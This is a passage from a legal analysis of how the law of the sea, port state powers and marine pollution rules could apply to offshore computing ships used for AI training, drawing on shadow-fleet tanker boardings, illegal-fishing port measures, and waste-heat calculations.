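On one view, the flag state's rights normally prevent other states from enforcing their law on a ship at sea, so any state may act against a ship that has no flag state. American courts take this view. In *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld jurisdiction over foreign crews who had carried marijuana on stateless ships, without requiring proof that the drugs were bound for the United States. An older British case, *Molvan v. Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948), upheld the forfeiture of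 a ship that a British destroyer had stopped on the high seas. It is weaker support because the ship was taking migrants to Palestine and the authorities applied Palestine's own immigration law.

The other view is that a state needs a further connection to act against a stateless ship, such as the nationality of the crew, the ship's destination or harm in the seizing state's territory. The text of UNCLOS favors this view, because Article 105 expressly lets every state seize a pirate ship and try the people on board, but the treaty gives no such power over stateless ships. People on a stateless ship also keep their own nationalities, so their governments can object to how another state treats them.

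The broader view has a practical advantage because no flag state could bring a claim for the ship as a whole. But the seizing state also needs a basis in its own law. If Portugal had extended its licensing law to stateless ships, it could board one, find an unlicensed training run and rely on the American position to seize it. *Norstar* would be little help to the owner because it protects ships that have a flag state. If Portugal's law did not apply beyond its territorial sea, its officers could confirm that the ship was stateless but might then have to leave.

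### False flags and the tanker fleet

Most of the recent practice on stateless ships involves the shadow fleet's oil tankers. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan 2026) puts the Russian part of the fleet at more than 700 vessels. The maritime data company Windward counted over 2,100 across all sanctioned trades in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

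Many of these ships claim flags they have no right to fly. Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, and linked 88% of them to Western sanctions. The IMO's count, which covers all kinds of ship, rose from 529 in April 2026 to 587 in November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, because the IMO updates its database when it receives information about a ship.

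Fraudsters create convincing registry websites and issue forged certificates. The IMO says that almost 40 member states have reported misuse of their flags, and that some countries without any international registry have found ships claiming their nationality, in a statement published by The Maritime Executive as *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). The landlocked Kyrgyz Republic has also warned the IMO about false use of its flag, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*.

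### What happened when navies boarded

MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow-fleet tankers between January and the start of December 2026. The outcomes of boardings varied widely.

The tanker *Smyrtos* had been on British and EU sanctions lists since October 2025. In June 2026, after sustained European pressure, Cameroon struck it and about 35 other vessels off its register. Days later, British marines boarded it by helicopter in the English Channel while it was carrying Russian oil, and the authorities held it at anchor in Weymouth Bay. Morgan cites article 110 as the legal ground for the boarding and British domestic law for what followed. But Morgan also says the ship was in British territorial waters, where the United Kingdom has sovereignty and would not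 have needed article 110.

In August an EU naval mission boarded the tanker *Sun* in the Mediterranean to check its flag. The ship's claimed registration in Cameroon dated from 2026. FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that a shipping database had listed it in 2025 under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin. Such a history can give a navy reasonable grounds for suspicion even if the latest registration turns out to be real.

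On 1 December Spanish sailors on another EU mission boarded the empty tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its papers, made further inquiries and confirmed that it had no valid flag, then let it continue. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the mission relied on article 110, which does not automatically allow a seizure for breaking sanctions. The mission said that what it learned could support new sanctions or action at the ship's destination port.

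In January 2026 the United States seized the tanker *Marinera* in the North Atlantic, although it flew the Russian flag. The ship had switched to that flag while the US Coast Guard was pursuing it, and the US government treated it as stateless. Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage, except for a real transfer of ownership or a "change of registry". The second exception is so broad that the rule is hard to apply.

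The *Smyrtos* and the *Soufia 1* were both stateless, but the British held one and the EU mission released the other. The ship the British held was close to their coast and loaded with sanctioned oil, and they had domestic powers ready to use. The ship the EU mission released was empty and far from Europe. The release shows that a navy can establish that a ship is stateless and still let it go. It does not prove that the EU accepts the narrow view of the law, since the EU may have lacked a suitable domestic law or a port to take the ship to.

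On 4 December about 40 countries met in Paris to discuss the shadow fleet, and some of them promised to board more ships. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* calls their statement a political commitment and "not a new legal power".

### What carries over to computing

A navy may board a stateless ship regardless of its cargo, so it could board a computing ship with a forged registration without knowing anything about the servers. Such a ship would probably be easier to find than a tanker, since a ship that computes in one area has less reason to keep moving.

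A drifting node would be harder to check. It has no master to produce papers, and it might have no IMO number either. The IMO notes that some ships don't get one because of their size or type. The guidelines accept electronic certificates and encourage registries to let anyone verify a registration online, which suggests a partial solution. A node could display its flag and a registration number on its hull, and a patrol could check them without boarding. Under the Marshall Islands treaty, the Marshall Islands will not object to the United States treating a suspected weapons carrier as stateless if the ship shows no flag or markings and has no papers. A computing agreement could apply the same rule to unmarked nodes.

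Pressing registries to remove ships could also work, as it did with Cameroon. But European governments made that request during a war, after years of diplomacy, and with published sanctions lists to support it. A government that wanted Panama to remove a computing ship from its registry would have to explain which rule the ship had broken.

The shadow fleet uses false flags largely because sanctions have made reputable registries unwilling to keep its ships. Computing ships face no such obstacle today, so an owner can register one properly in Liberia or the Marshall Islands. Other states then have no grounds under article 110 to board it. The owner of a ship carrying expensive chips would also have more to lose by using a forged certificate than the owner of an old tanker.

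Tankers are also vulnerable because they have to deliver cargo. Satellites and port records can show where a tanker loaded its oil, sanctions set out how officials should respond, and the next port can refuse or detain the ship. A computing ship sends its product by satellite, so it doesn't need to enter a port to deliver it. Action at the destination port, which the EU mission had in mind for the *Soufia 1*, would have little effect on a computing ship that stayed at sea for years.

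Naval capacity is a problem in both cases. MarineLink notes that European navies are short of ships and people even for the main shipping lanes, and a drifting node might be a week's sailing from the nearest patrol.

A powerful state can also protect a ship that other states believe they may stop. After Estonia's navy tried to divert a suspected shadow-fleet tanker in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet. EU Insider reports that more of the tankers are now moving to the Russian flag and that the Russian navy has begun to escort some of them. The owner of a computing ship under pressure could likewise register it with a government that wanted the computing power and had a navy to defend the ship.

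## What can a port state demand of a computing ship?

If Portugal can't board a Panamanian computing ship at sea, it can wait until the ship needs a port. Most ports lie in internal waters, where the coastal state has sovereignty. Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016), in *Port State Jurisdiction*, explain that foreign ships have no general right to enter ports and must obey local law while there.

A port state can refuse a ship entry, set conditions for entry, inspect and detain the ship, and in rare cases punish it for something it did elsewhere. The first three powers are much better established in law than the fourth.

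Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans a ship that would compute while in port. This is the simplest case, because the port state can apply its own law to the servers. Port states usually leave a ship's internal affairs, such as crew discipline, to the flag state, but selling computing to customers ashore is hardly an internal affair. A port state's power to make demands is less clear when a ship computes in mid-ocean and enters port only for fuel or repairs.

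### Refusing entry

Ships in distress are the main exception to a port state's power to refuse entry. Custom has long allowed them to seek shelter, mainly to save lives, but states have become less willing to accept damaged ships once the crew is safe. In November 2002 Spain ordered the leaking tanker *Prestige* away from its coast after helicopters had lifted off most of the crew, and the ship later broke in two and sank. The operator of an uncrewed drifting node would therefore have a weak claim to shelter.

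Some states have promised each other port access in trade treaties. Article 300 of UNCLOS also forbids states to abuse their rights, so a ban that singled out one country's ships for no good reason could be challenged. Ryngaert and Ringbom think the strongest limits come from the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which are outside the law of the sea. Under those rules, a port ban that restricts trade in goods may need a public policy justification. A computing ship mainly sells a service, so Panama might have to rely on Portugal's commitments on trade in services instead. Panama's complaint would be strongest if Portugal let its own data centers do the same work without a license.

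States have closed ports over conduct on the high seas before. Chile shut its ports to Spanish ships that caught swordfish on the high seas beyond its EEZ. The European Community complained to the WTO, and Chile took the dispute to ITLOS. The EU later closed its own ports to Faroese ships over herring and mackerel, and it also faced both WTO and law of the sea proceedings. The governments settled both disputes, so no tribunal ruled on whether the closures were lawful.

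### Setting conditions for entry

Article 25(2) lets a state take the necessary steps in its territorial sea to stop a ship bound for port from breaking the conditions of admission. Portugal could therefore turn back a computing ship on its way to Lisbon if the ship did not meet those conditions.

Article 211(3) covers pollution-prevention conditions, which a state must publish and report to the IMO. Kopela points out in *Port-state Jurisdiction, Extraterritoriality and the Protection of Global Commons* that the paragraph doesn't limit these conditions to international standards, so a state may set stricter ones. A rule about AI training has nothing to do with pollution, so Portugal would have to base it on its sovereignty over the port.

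A port state can justify conditions on a ship's design or equipment more easily than conditions on what the ship did at sea. Kopela observes that a *static* requirement, such as one about a ship's design, applies throughout the voyage. A ship that breaks the requirement at sea is still breaking it when it reaches port. On that basis, Portugal could require sealed meters on the servers of every computing ship that enters. A training run that ended in mid-ocean, by contrast, is over before the ship arrives.

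The trained model might still be on board, however. Portugal could prohibit anyone from possessing an unlicensed model on its territory, much as it could prohibit a dangerous cargo. But the owner could send the model ashore by satellite and delete the copy on board before the ship enters port.

Even an equipment rule can fail if its main effect is at sea. In *Sellers v. Maritime Safety Inspector* (1999), a New Zealand court held that New Zealand could not require a foreign yacht leaving for the high seas to carry certain radio and emergency equipment. A shipowner could make the same argument against a rule requiring meters that record computing in mid-ocean. In 2006, a Swedish court did let the port of Helsingborg make regular ferries reduce their nitrogen oxide emissions, but those emissions occurred in the port itself.

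### What port inspectors check

Maritime authorities coordinate their inspections through regional agreements such as the Paris and Tokyo MoUs. Barnes notes that weak supervision by flag states helped bring about this system. The agreements concern port state *control*, which enforces international rules. Coelho distinguishes this from port state *jurisdiction*, which can be a basis for a state's own legislation.

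An inspection usually goes like this:

1. The port authority selects a ship by its risk, based on factors such as its age and type, its past inspections, and the records of its flag and operating company.
2. An inspector checks the ship's certificates and the crew's documents, then walks around the ship to judge its general condition.
3. If there are "clear grounds" to doubt that the ship or crew meets the rules, the inspector looks more closely and may ask for a fire or lifeboat drill.
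4. The inspector records any defects and sets deadlines for fixing them. If a defect is clearly dangerous to safety, health or the environment, the authority detains the ship and informs the flag state.
5. The ship may leave after repairs, or sail to a repair yard if the port can't do the work. Repeated detentions, or sailing without permission, can lead to a ban from every port in the region.

Detentions are fairly common. The Paris MoU (2026) reports a detention rate of 4.18% for 2025, up from 4.03% in 2024, and 19 bans. In the Asia-Pacific, authorities carried out 35,546 inspections on 19,980 ships in 2025, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. LMITAC (2026), citing a study by safety equipment suppliers, reports 1,255 detentions there that year, up from 526 in 2021. The 2025 figure is about 3.5% of inspections. The Black Sea rate was 9.07%, according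 to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

The defects behind these figures concern safety, crews and pollution. In Paris MoU ports, fire safety made up 16.8% of the defects found in 2025, ship structure and electrical systems 11.6%, and crew health and welfare 10.0%. In the Black Sea, the defects serious enough to detain a ship most often concerned safe navigation.

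A port inspector could detain a computing ship over bad wiring in its server hall or batteries that might catch fire. The inspection rule closest to computing is that shipping companies should manage cyber risks to the ship's own systems. Inspectors have no mandate to check what customer data the servers hold or which models they train. If a port authority used a minor wiring fault as a pretext for stopping a training run, the ship's owner could claim compensation for undue detention.

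Portugal could send other officials aboard under its ordinary law. Police investigating a crime in Portugal, such as the theft of training data, could get a warrant and search the servers at the quay without relying on the Paris MoU.

### Punishing conduct at sea

UNCLOS expressly lets port states prosecute foreign ships for conduct on the high seas only when that conduct is a polluting discharge. Under article 218, the ship must be in port voluntarily, and the discharge must have violated international rules, not just the port state's own. If the discharge happened in another state's waters, the port state needs a request from that state, the flag state or a state that the discharge harmed or threatened, unless the pollution has reached the port state's waters or is likely to. Article 228 then usually lets the flag state take over by starting its own case within six months.

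Portugal could use article 218 against a computing ship that illegally discharged oily waste in the mid-Atlantic, but not against one that trained a model there.

In *Declaration of Judge Kittichaisaree*, a separate statement in the *Norstar* case, the judge accepts that in rare circumstances a state might rely instead on harmful effects in its territory or a threat to its security. A government that thought a model could help someone build a biological weapon might try the security argument. A missing license alone would be a much weaker basis for that argument.

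States hardly ever use article 218, even against oil pollution. Ryngaert and Ringbom explain that a state would have to spend its own money on a case that mostly benefits others, and strict enforcement might drive ships to other ports. A state might be more willing to act against a training run that it thought endangered its own people.

### Can entry conditions reach the high seas?

Portugal could also try to regulate the training run indirectly, by closing its ports to any ship that has trained a large model without a Portuguese license. Lawyers disagree about how far a state may use entry conditions in this way.

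Supporters of a broad power argue that the port state is controlling its own territory. Kopela describes the lawyer Lindy Johnson's argument that a ship can be taken to consent to a port's conditions if it enters voluntarily after the state has published them. Others argue that entering in breach of a condition is itself an act in the port, so the state may punish it.

Brian Smith, a critic of that approach, calls such conditions "tactical avoidances" of the rules on jurisdiction. In his view, a state that regulates conduct elsewhere needs a separate legal ground, such as the nationality of the people involved. Ted McDorman, a Canadian law professor, similarly argues that a ship's arrival in port doesn't make a questionable law enforceable against it. If consent were enough, a port state could regulate almost anything a ship had done anywhere.

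Erik Molenaar takes a position between the two, distinguishing punishments, such as fines and arrest, from denying a benefit to which the ship has no right. A state can more easily justify denying entry than imposing a fine for the same conduct. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, because a ban from all EU ports may cost an owner more than a fine. But the distinction makes legal sense, since a ship that Portugal turns away has lost nothing it was entitled to. Several scholars whom Kittichaisaree cites also accept that a state may deny access but not that it may prosecute.

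*Norstar* makes it riskier for a port state to punish conduct at sea, but the tribunal did not rule on refusing entry. Honniball (2019) criticizes the judgment for overlooking the powers that states have under customary law. He cites port laws comparable to the US Lacey Act, which bans trade in illegally caught fish. These laws apply to conduct in port, but whether that conduct is illegal depends on what happened at sea. In his view, the tribunal should have asked whether the part of the alleged crime that took place in Italy connected Italy closely enough to the whole crime. Under that test, Portugal would have a reasonable case against someone who brought an unlicensed model into Lisbon, but a poor one if the ship came in only to refuel.

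The EU is testing how far port entry conditions can reach by charging ships for their carbon emissions. The charges cover half the emissions from a voyage between an EU port and a port outside the EU, including emissions on the high seas. Amira, in *Perluasan Port-State Jurisdiction dalam EU ETS Sektor Pelayarn Berdasarkan Analisis UNCLOS 1982*, finds that the scheme doesn't automatically violate UNCLOS, because it is tied to port access, but considers the 50% formula a problematic expansion of port states' power. A training run that a ship finished months before it came to Lisbon would have a weaker link to the port than the emissions from a voyage that ended there.

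Portugal could also define the offense as an act committed in port. States already prosecute ships for presenting a false oil record book in port, rather than for the discharge it conceals. Ryngaert and Ringbom note that other states have rarely protested such methods. Portugal could require a log of large training runs and prosecute a captain who showed its officials a false one. Panama might object that the real target was the computing at sea, but the captain would have lied in Lisbon. Portugal could not prosecute an honest captain this way, though the log might give it a reason to refuse the ship entry next time.

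### The agreement on illegal fishing

The Port State Measures Agreement, which targets illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, is the fullest model for using ports to police conduct at sea. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted it in 2009, and it came into force in 2016.

Each party designates the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use. A vessel must request entry in advance and give details such as its identity, fishing licenses and catch on board. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must either refuse entry or let the vessel in only to inspect it and take other action at least as effective as a refusal.

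If such a vessel is already in port, the port state must not let it land, transfer or process fish. It must also deny the vessel fuel, supplies, maintenance and dry-docking, except services essential to the safety of the ship or the safety or health of the crew. Being denied these services affects even a vessel that has already sold its catch elsewhere.

The agreement also lets a port state ask a vessel's flag state to confirm that the catch complied with the rules of the regional fisheries organization. If the flag state doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the port state must deny the vessel these services.

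After an inspection, the port state sends its findings to the flag state and other governments concerned. If there are clear grounds to suspect illegal fishing, the flag state must investigate, act if it has enough evidence, and report what it did. Sharing information can make up for limited resources. Ryngaert and Ringbom mention several African countries that pooled information with help from a nongovernmental organization and stopped a South Korean-flagged vessel's illegal fishing.

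Kittichaisaree stresses that the agreement doesn't let a port state take enforcement measures against a foreign vessel without the flag state's consent. When governments negotiated a 1995 treaty on fish stocks, the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Poland had already insisted on leaving out the term "port State enforcement".

### EU port bans on tankers

The EU uses port bans more aggressively against Russia's shadow fleet. It puts ships on a public list and closes its ports to them without first having to prove in court that they broke a rule. In July 2026 it added 41 ships to the 632 already listed, according to the European Commission. By November the list had more than 690, according to an EU commissioner quoted in FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026). Later that month the Commission proposed adding over 70 more, and all 27 member states must approve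 the proposal (FleetLeaks, *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers*, 2026).

The measures also reach ships that never call at an EU port. West P&I's *EU Sanctions 21st Sanctions Package* explains that listed ships lose access to many maritime services, including insurance, and that the EU bans ship-to-ship transfers involving them. In July the EU extended its listing criteria to ships that serve the tankers, and listed five that had regularly refuelled them. Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* notes that the new criteria also cover tugs.

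These measures have made the tankers' business harder but haven't ended it. FleetLeaks cites a count of 166 shadow-fleet tankers carrying Russian oil in August 2026. A ship can operate without EU ports and services if buyers and suppliers elsewhere will still deal with it.

### How the fishing model would apply to computing

A group of port states could adapt most of the fishing agreement to computing ships.

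| Measure | Version for a computing ship |
|---|---|
| Designated ports | Ports with staff who can examine servers and their records |
| Advance notice | Number and type of chips, power used since the last port call, large training runs and who ordered them |
| Confirmation by the flag state | A statement that each large run had any license the flag state requires |
| Denial of services | No fuel, repairs, replacement servers or dry-docking |
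| Information sharing | A common record of inspections and of ships that ports have refused |

The first difficulty is deciding which ships to refuse. A fishing vessel may break the terms of its license, a coastal state's law or the rules of a regional fisheries organization. Without similar rules for AI training, a flag state that has no licensing law could truthfully confirm that a training run broke none of its rules. Port states would have to agree on a standard, or each could apply its own law and face the objections to regulating activity on the high seas.

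Inspectors would also find it harder to verify the information. They can weigh a fishing vessel's catch and compare it with the license, but a ship's computing records could be incomplete or false. Power use and fuel purchases would roughly indicate how much the ship had computed, but not what it had computed. Sealed meters would help if port states could require them.

A computing ship, unlike a fishing vessel, doesn't need a port to deliver its product, so port states' leverage would come mainly from the ship's need for fuel, repairs and replacement parts. That leverage would depend on how often the ship's hardware needed service.

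Rival ports would weaken that leverage further. If Lisbon refused a computing ship, the owner might send it to Casablanca. A joint EU ban would close many more ports but would not bind Morocco. The Paris MoU's committee has likewise acknowledged that its inspections can't deal with ships that avoid its ports, according to Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector*. Ryngaert and Ringbom observe that port controls work best where ships have few alternatives. Fishing and cargo ships often need access to a particular market, but a computing ship could use any port with suitable fuel, technicians and spare parts.

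An owner might also stay out of port longer by having fuel and new servers delivered at sea. Port states could respond by refusing entry to the supply ships too, as the EU has done with tankers. That would put pressure on a supplier that also served other customers in those ports, but less on one with a dedicated ship and a friendly home port.

Drifting nodes would need a different version of the rules, because a node might go years without entering a port under its own power. Port states could require any vessel that maintains nodes at sea or tows them in for repair to report which nodes it visited and what equipment it replaced. They could refuse the vessel entry if its operator would not provide those records.

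## Does waste heat give states a further ground to regulate?

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and at sea most of that heat goes into the water. If the heat counts as pollution, the environmental articles of UNCLOS apply to the data center whatever its servers compute. Those articles mainly place duties on states that already have authority over the data center and give other states only limited new powers.

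### Heat as pollution

Article 1(1)(4) defines marine pollution as people's direct or indirect introduction of "substances or energy" that cause or are likely to cause harm. The harms it lists include damage to marine life, interference with fishing and other legitimate uses of the sea, and seawater that is less fit for use. A fish farm that drew in warm water from a nearby data center could complain of the last harm.

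An early draft, the United Nations' *Informal single negotiating text, part III*, already included energy in its definition of marine pollution, but covered only introductions "resulting in" harm. The final text also covers introductions likely to cause harm, so a state doesn't have to wait for harm to occur before it acts.

ITLOS (2024) interpreted the definition in an advisory opinion on climate change, which a group of small island states had requested. It identified three tests, all of which an activity must meet to count as pollution:

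1. There is a substance or a form of energy.
2. People introduce it into the marine environment, directly or indirectly.
3. It causes harm or is likely to.

The tribunal noted that heat is a form of energy. It found that greenhouse gas emissions met the definition's three tests, partly because they trap heat that the ocean then stores. Some participants had objected that this would make new law, but the tribunal read the definition as covering anything that meets the tests.

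A data center's waste heat meets the first two tests more plainly than a coal plant's carbon dioxide does, because it goes straight into the sea. The third test is harder to meet, because a state that objected to one barge would need evidence about that barge and that site, whereas on climate change the tribunal could rely on years of reports from the UN's panel of climate scientists. The tribunal observed that the definition doesn't specify how much harm is enough. The tribunal's advisory opinions also aren't binding.

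It is unclear how the second test applies to a drifting node that takes its energy from waves. That energy would have ended up as heat in the sea anyway, so the node concentrates heat in one place without adding much overall. The question hardly matters at 30 kilowatts, the output of Panthalassa's Ocean-3.

### How much seawater does 100 MW of heat need?

Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4.1 megajoules, so warming it by 5 °C takes about 20.5 megajoules. A data center that releases 100 MW of heat gives off 100 megajoules every second, enough to warm about 5 cubic meters of seawater by 5 °C. That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under nine minutes. To keep the warming to 1 °C, the operator would have to pump five times as much water.

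Chin and colleagues put the water leaving such cooling systems at 3 to 5 °C above its surroundings, which they consider comparable to existing industrial discharges. A large coastal power station releases far more heat. For example, a nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity discards roughly 2,000 MW of heat, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. With a 5 °C rise, the top of that range, it would need about 100 cubic meters of seawater per second.

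Regulators already treat warm water from power plants as a use of the sea. For example, the 44-hectare sea area of a power project at Caojing, on the Shanghai coast, includes a 3.4-hectare temperature-rise zone, according to a Chinese government report, the East China Sea Survey Center's *漕泾综合能源中心二期项目用海变更海域使用论证报告书* (2025).

Warm water discharged from a data center cools as it mixes with the sea. If one part of discharge that is 5 °C warmer than the sea mixes with four parts of seawater, the mixture is only 1 °C warmer. Most published figures for offshore data centers describe the surrounding water rather than the water at the outlet, and they come from small installations. Microsoft's researchers wrote that water a few meters downstream of a Natick capsule would warm by "a few thousandths of a degree" at most, but that capsule drew only 240 kilowatts.

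The Chinese figure is harder to interpret. Kshetri (2026), in *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, reports that HiCloud found a rise of less than 1 °C near its Hainan site. When Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* raised environmental concerns, the company gave a similar figure but attributed it to a 2020 assessment of a test pod in the Pearl River. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to warming around the commercial modules off Hainan, and it is an even poorer guide to warming at the Shanghai site at its planned 24 MW.

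### When is harm likely?

The harm from waste heat depends on how much is released, how quickly the water mixes and what lives there. Chin and colleagues consider the warming negligible in open water at current scales. They see more risk in enclosed or semi-enclosed waters, and near coral reefs or the spawning grounds of cold-water fish.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a 150 MW cluster would warm calm water by about 0.7 °C, and by up to 2.4 °C in summer, when a warm layer settles on top of colder water. Summer is also when marine heat waves put the most strain on sea life. Scientific American cites a 2022 paper warning that during a heat wave the water discharged would be even warmer and hold less oxygen.

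Kshetri points out that several sites together could cause harm that one would not. Entrepreneur's *While the U.S. Fights Over Where to Put AI Data Centers* reports plans for a 500 MW expansion in China and scientists' warnings that the heat could cause toxic algal blooms and deprive the water of oxygen. Removing 500 MW of heat would take about 25 cubic meters of seawater per second if the water warmed by 5 °C.

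On this evidence, a single 50 MW barge on an open coast with strong currents would probably not pollute in the legal sense, except perhaps close to its outlet, but it might in a shallow bay with coral.

### Preventing and assessing harm

Article 192 requires every state to protect and preserve the marine environment. Article 194 requires states to take all necessary measures against pollution from any source. Its list of sources includes "other installations and devices operating in the marine environment", which fits a data center well.

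Under article 194(2), a state must also ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control don't cause pollution that damages other states' environment or spreads beyond the areas where the state has sovereign rights. If Portugal approved a row of barges near its maritime border with Spain, it would have to consider where currents would carry the warm water.

These are duties of due diligence, like the flag state's duty over fishing. ITLOS said in 2024 that the standard can be even stricter when pollution crosses a border, and that a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore a risk.

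The tribunal added that activities on board a ship may fall under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. Panama would therefore have to take reasonable steps against harmful heat from a Panamanian computing ship in the mid-Atlantic. Another state could base a complaint about heat on a duty in UNCLOS, but the treaty contains no such duty about AI training.

If a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity under its jurisdiction or control may cause "substantial pollution" or "significant and harmful changes", article 206 also requires it to assess the effects as far as practicable and report the results. Article 204 then requires it to monitor the effects of activities it permits.

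A state can lose a case on article 206 alone. In the 2016 *South China Sea* arbitration, China said it had studied the effects of building artificial islands on reefs. The tribunal could not tell whether China had made a proper assessment, but it found a breach because China had not communicated one. A government that approved a large data center on a reef and did not communicate its study could lose in the same way.

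### Different rules for installations and ships

The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over a data center in its EEZ that counts as an installation. Article 208 requires the state to regulate pollution from the installation, and article 214 requires it to enforce its rules. Those rules may be stricter than international standards but not less effective. Portugal could limit a moored barge's outlet temperature, keep the barge away from spawning grounds or make it reduce power during a heat wave.

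International standards limit what a coastal state may require of a foreign *ship* in its EEZ. Article 211(5) allows only pollution laws that conform to generally accepted international rules and give effect to them. The main rules are in MARPOL, which covers oil, chemicals, sewage, garbage and air pollution but sets no limit on the temperature of cooling water. Portugal therefore could not impose its own heat limit on a Panamanian computing ship 100 nautical miles offshore.

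| Location | Installation | Foreign ship |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Coastal state may set its own heat limit | Coastal state may set its own heat limit, but must not hamper innocent passage |
| EEZ | Coastal state must regulate pollution and may go beyond international standards | Coastal state may apply only international standards, and none limits heat |
| High seas | States with jurisdiction or control must prevent harm | Flag state must prevent harm |

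Article 211(6) allows one exception for a small area. A coastal state can ask the IMO to recognize that a clearly defined part of its EEZ needs special protection. If the IMO agrees, the state may add its own rules on discharges, which could include warm water. The IMO has up to 12 months to decide, and foreign ships don't have to comply until 15 months after the request. The state still may not impose its own standards for a ship's design or equipment, so it could limit the temperature of the discharge but not prescribe a cooling system.

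Portugal would have stronger grounds to regulate if the ship burned fuel. MARPOL limits the sulfur in marine fuel and the nitrogen oxides from large diesel engines, and a ship that runs servers on diesel power would burn a lot of fuel. But a coastal state's enforcement powers over pollution in the EEZ increase in steps. Under article 220, the state may ask for information if it has clear grounds to believe that a ship broke the rules. If the ship refuses to answer or gives a plainly false answer, the state may inspect it over a substantial discharge that causes or threatens significant pollution. It may detain the ship only if it has clear objective evidence of a discharge that caused or threatened major damage.

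A barge that pumps warm water into Portugal's EEZ must meet Portuguese heat limits if it is an installation, but may face none if it is a foreign ship. Operators therefore have an incentive to call a floating data center a ship.

Close to shore, states can usually rely on ordinary domestic permits. The startup NetworkOcean planned to submerge a test capsule of about half a megawatt in San Francisco Bay for just an hour. Teague and colleagues report that two California agencies objected that it lacked the required permits.

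### The High Seas Treaty

Article 206 leaves the details of an assessment to each state. The High Seas Treaty, formally an agreement under UNCLOS on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, sets many of those details for activities on the high seas and the international seabed. Governments adopted it in 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026.

The party with "jurisdiction or control" over a planned activity must make sure that someone assesses it. For a computing ship or a registered node, that party is most naturally the flag state. The treaty doesn't define "jurisdiction or control", so the responsible party is less clear for a platform that no state has registered. Both the state that authorized the platform and the operator's home state might have to act, or each might leave the assessment to the other.

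Suppose a company wants to run a 100 MW computing ship under Panama's flag in one part of the mid-Atlantic. Panama and Portugal are both parties to the treaty. The process would go like this:

1. Panama considers whether the plan may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment. If it may, or if the effects are unknown or poorly understood, Panama must screen it. Harvard University's *Environmental Impact Assessment* sets out this threshold in a guide to the treaty.
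2. The screening asks whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the ship may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, as in article 206. Panama looks at the technology, the location, how long the ship will stay and the combined effect with other activities.
3. If Panama decides that no full assessment is necessary, it publishes its reasons. Other parties have 40 days to register their views, and the treaty's scientific body may make recommendations. Panama must consider them but may keep its decision.
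4. If a full assessment is necessary, Panama must give notice and invite comments. Any state may comment, as may scientists, civil society groups and the general public. Nearby coastal states get particular attention if they could be among the most affected.
5. Panama decides whether the ship may operate. It may approve the plan only if it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm. IUCN's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026) explains that Panama must then post its decision and any conditions on the treaty's public information platform.

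The screening threshold is low. One 30-kilowatt node would give off negligible heat, but an operator planning thousands of them would struggle to argue that their combined effects were well understood. Screening would also cover other effects, such as collisions with whales, which might matter more than the heat.

Panama does not have to repeat an equivalent assessment already made under other rules, but it must publish the earlier report. The treaty also applies to some data centers in national waters. If Portugal found that a barge in its EEZ might seriously harm the high seas, it would have to assess that harm, but could use its own procedure.

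The treaty's main weakness is that the shipowner chooses the state that makes the final decision. Portugal can comment on the Panamanian ship but can't veto it. But if Panama skipped the screening, Portugal would have a fairly simple case under the treaty, which uses the same dispute procedures as UNCLOS. Proving that Panama had published no screening decision would be much easier than proving that it had supervised the ship too loosely.

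The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but is not a party, so a US-registered node would not need an assessment under it. International courts have treated the duty to assess serious cross-border harm as part of customary law, which binds the United States, but that duty does not include the treaty's deadlines or public comments. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are largely exempt from the treaty and from UNCLOS's environmental articles.

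### What a heat rule can't control

A 100 MW data center gives off the same heat whether it trains an AI model or renders films. An environmental regulator can decide where the data center goes, how warm its discharge may be and when it must reduce power, but none of those decisions depends on what the servers compute.

A heat limit restricts the *amount* of computing, since a data center that may release only 20 MW of heat can use only about 20 MW of electricity. But as chips become more efficient, the same limit would allow more computing. Temperature and flow records, like a ship's fuel purchases, would show only roughly how much computing the servers had done.

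A state might still use heat as a pretext. If Portugal objected to an unlicensed training run on a Panamanian ship, it could complain about the cooling water instead. Article 194(4) forbids states acting against pollution to interfere unjustifiably with other states' lawful activities, and Panama could argue that Portugal had ignored the cooling water from other ships. Portugal would not need a pretext for an installation in its own EEZ, because it could regulate the computing directly under article 60.

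An operator can meet most heat rules by moving to deep, open water, where the heat disperses quickly. Moving to the high seas would also take the data center out of the coastal state's EEZ.

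## What happened when earlier ventures moved offshore to avoid regulation?

Governments have dealt with radio stations, self-declared republics and floating homes that tried to escape laws by going to sea, but not yet with a data center that did so.

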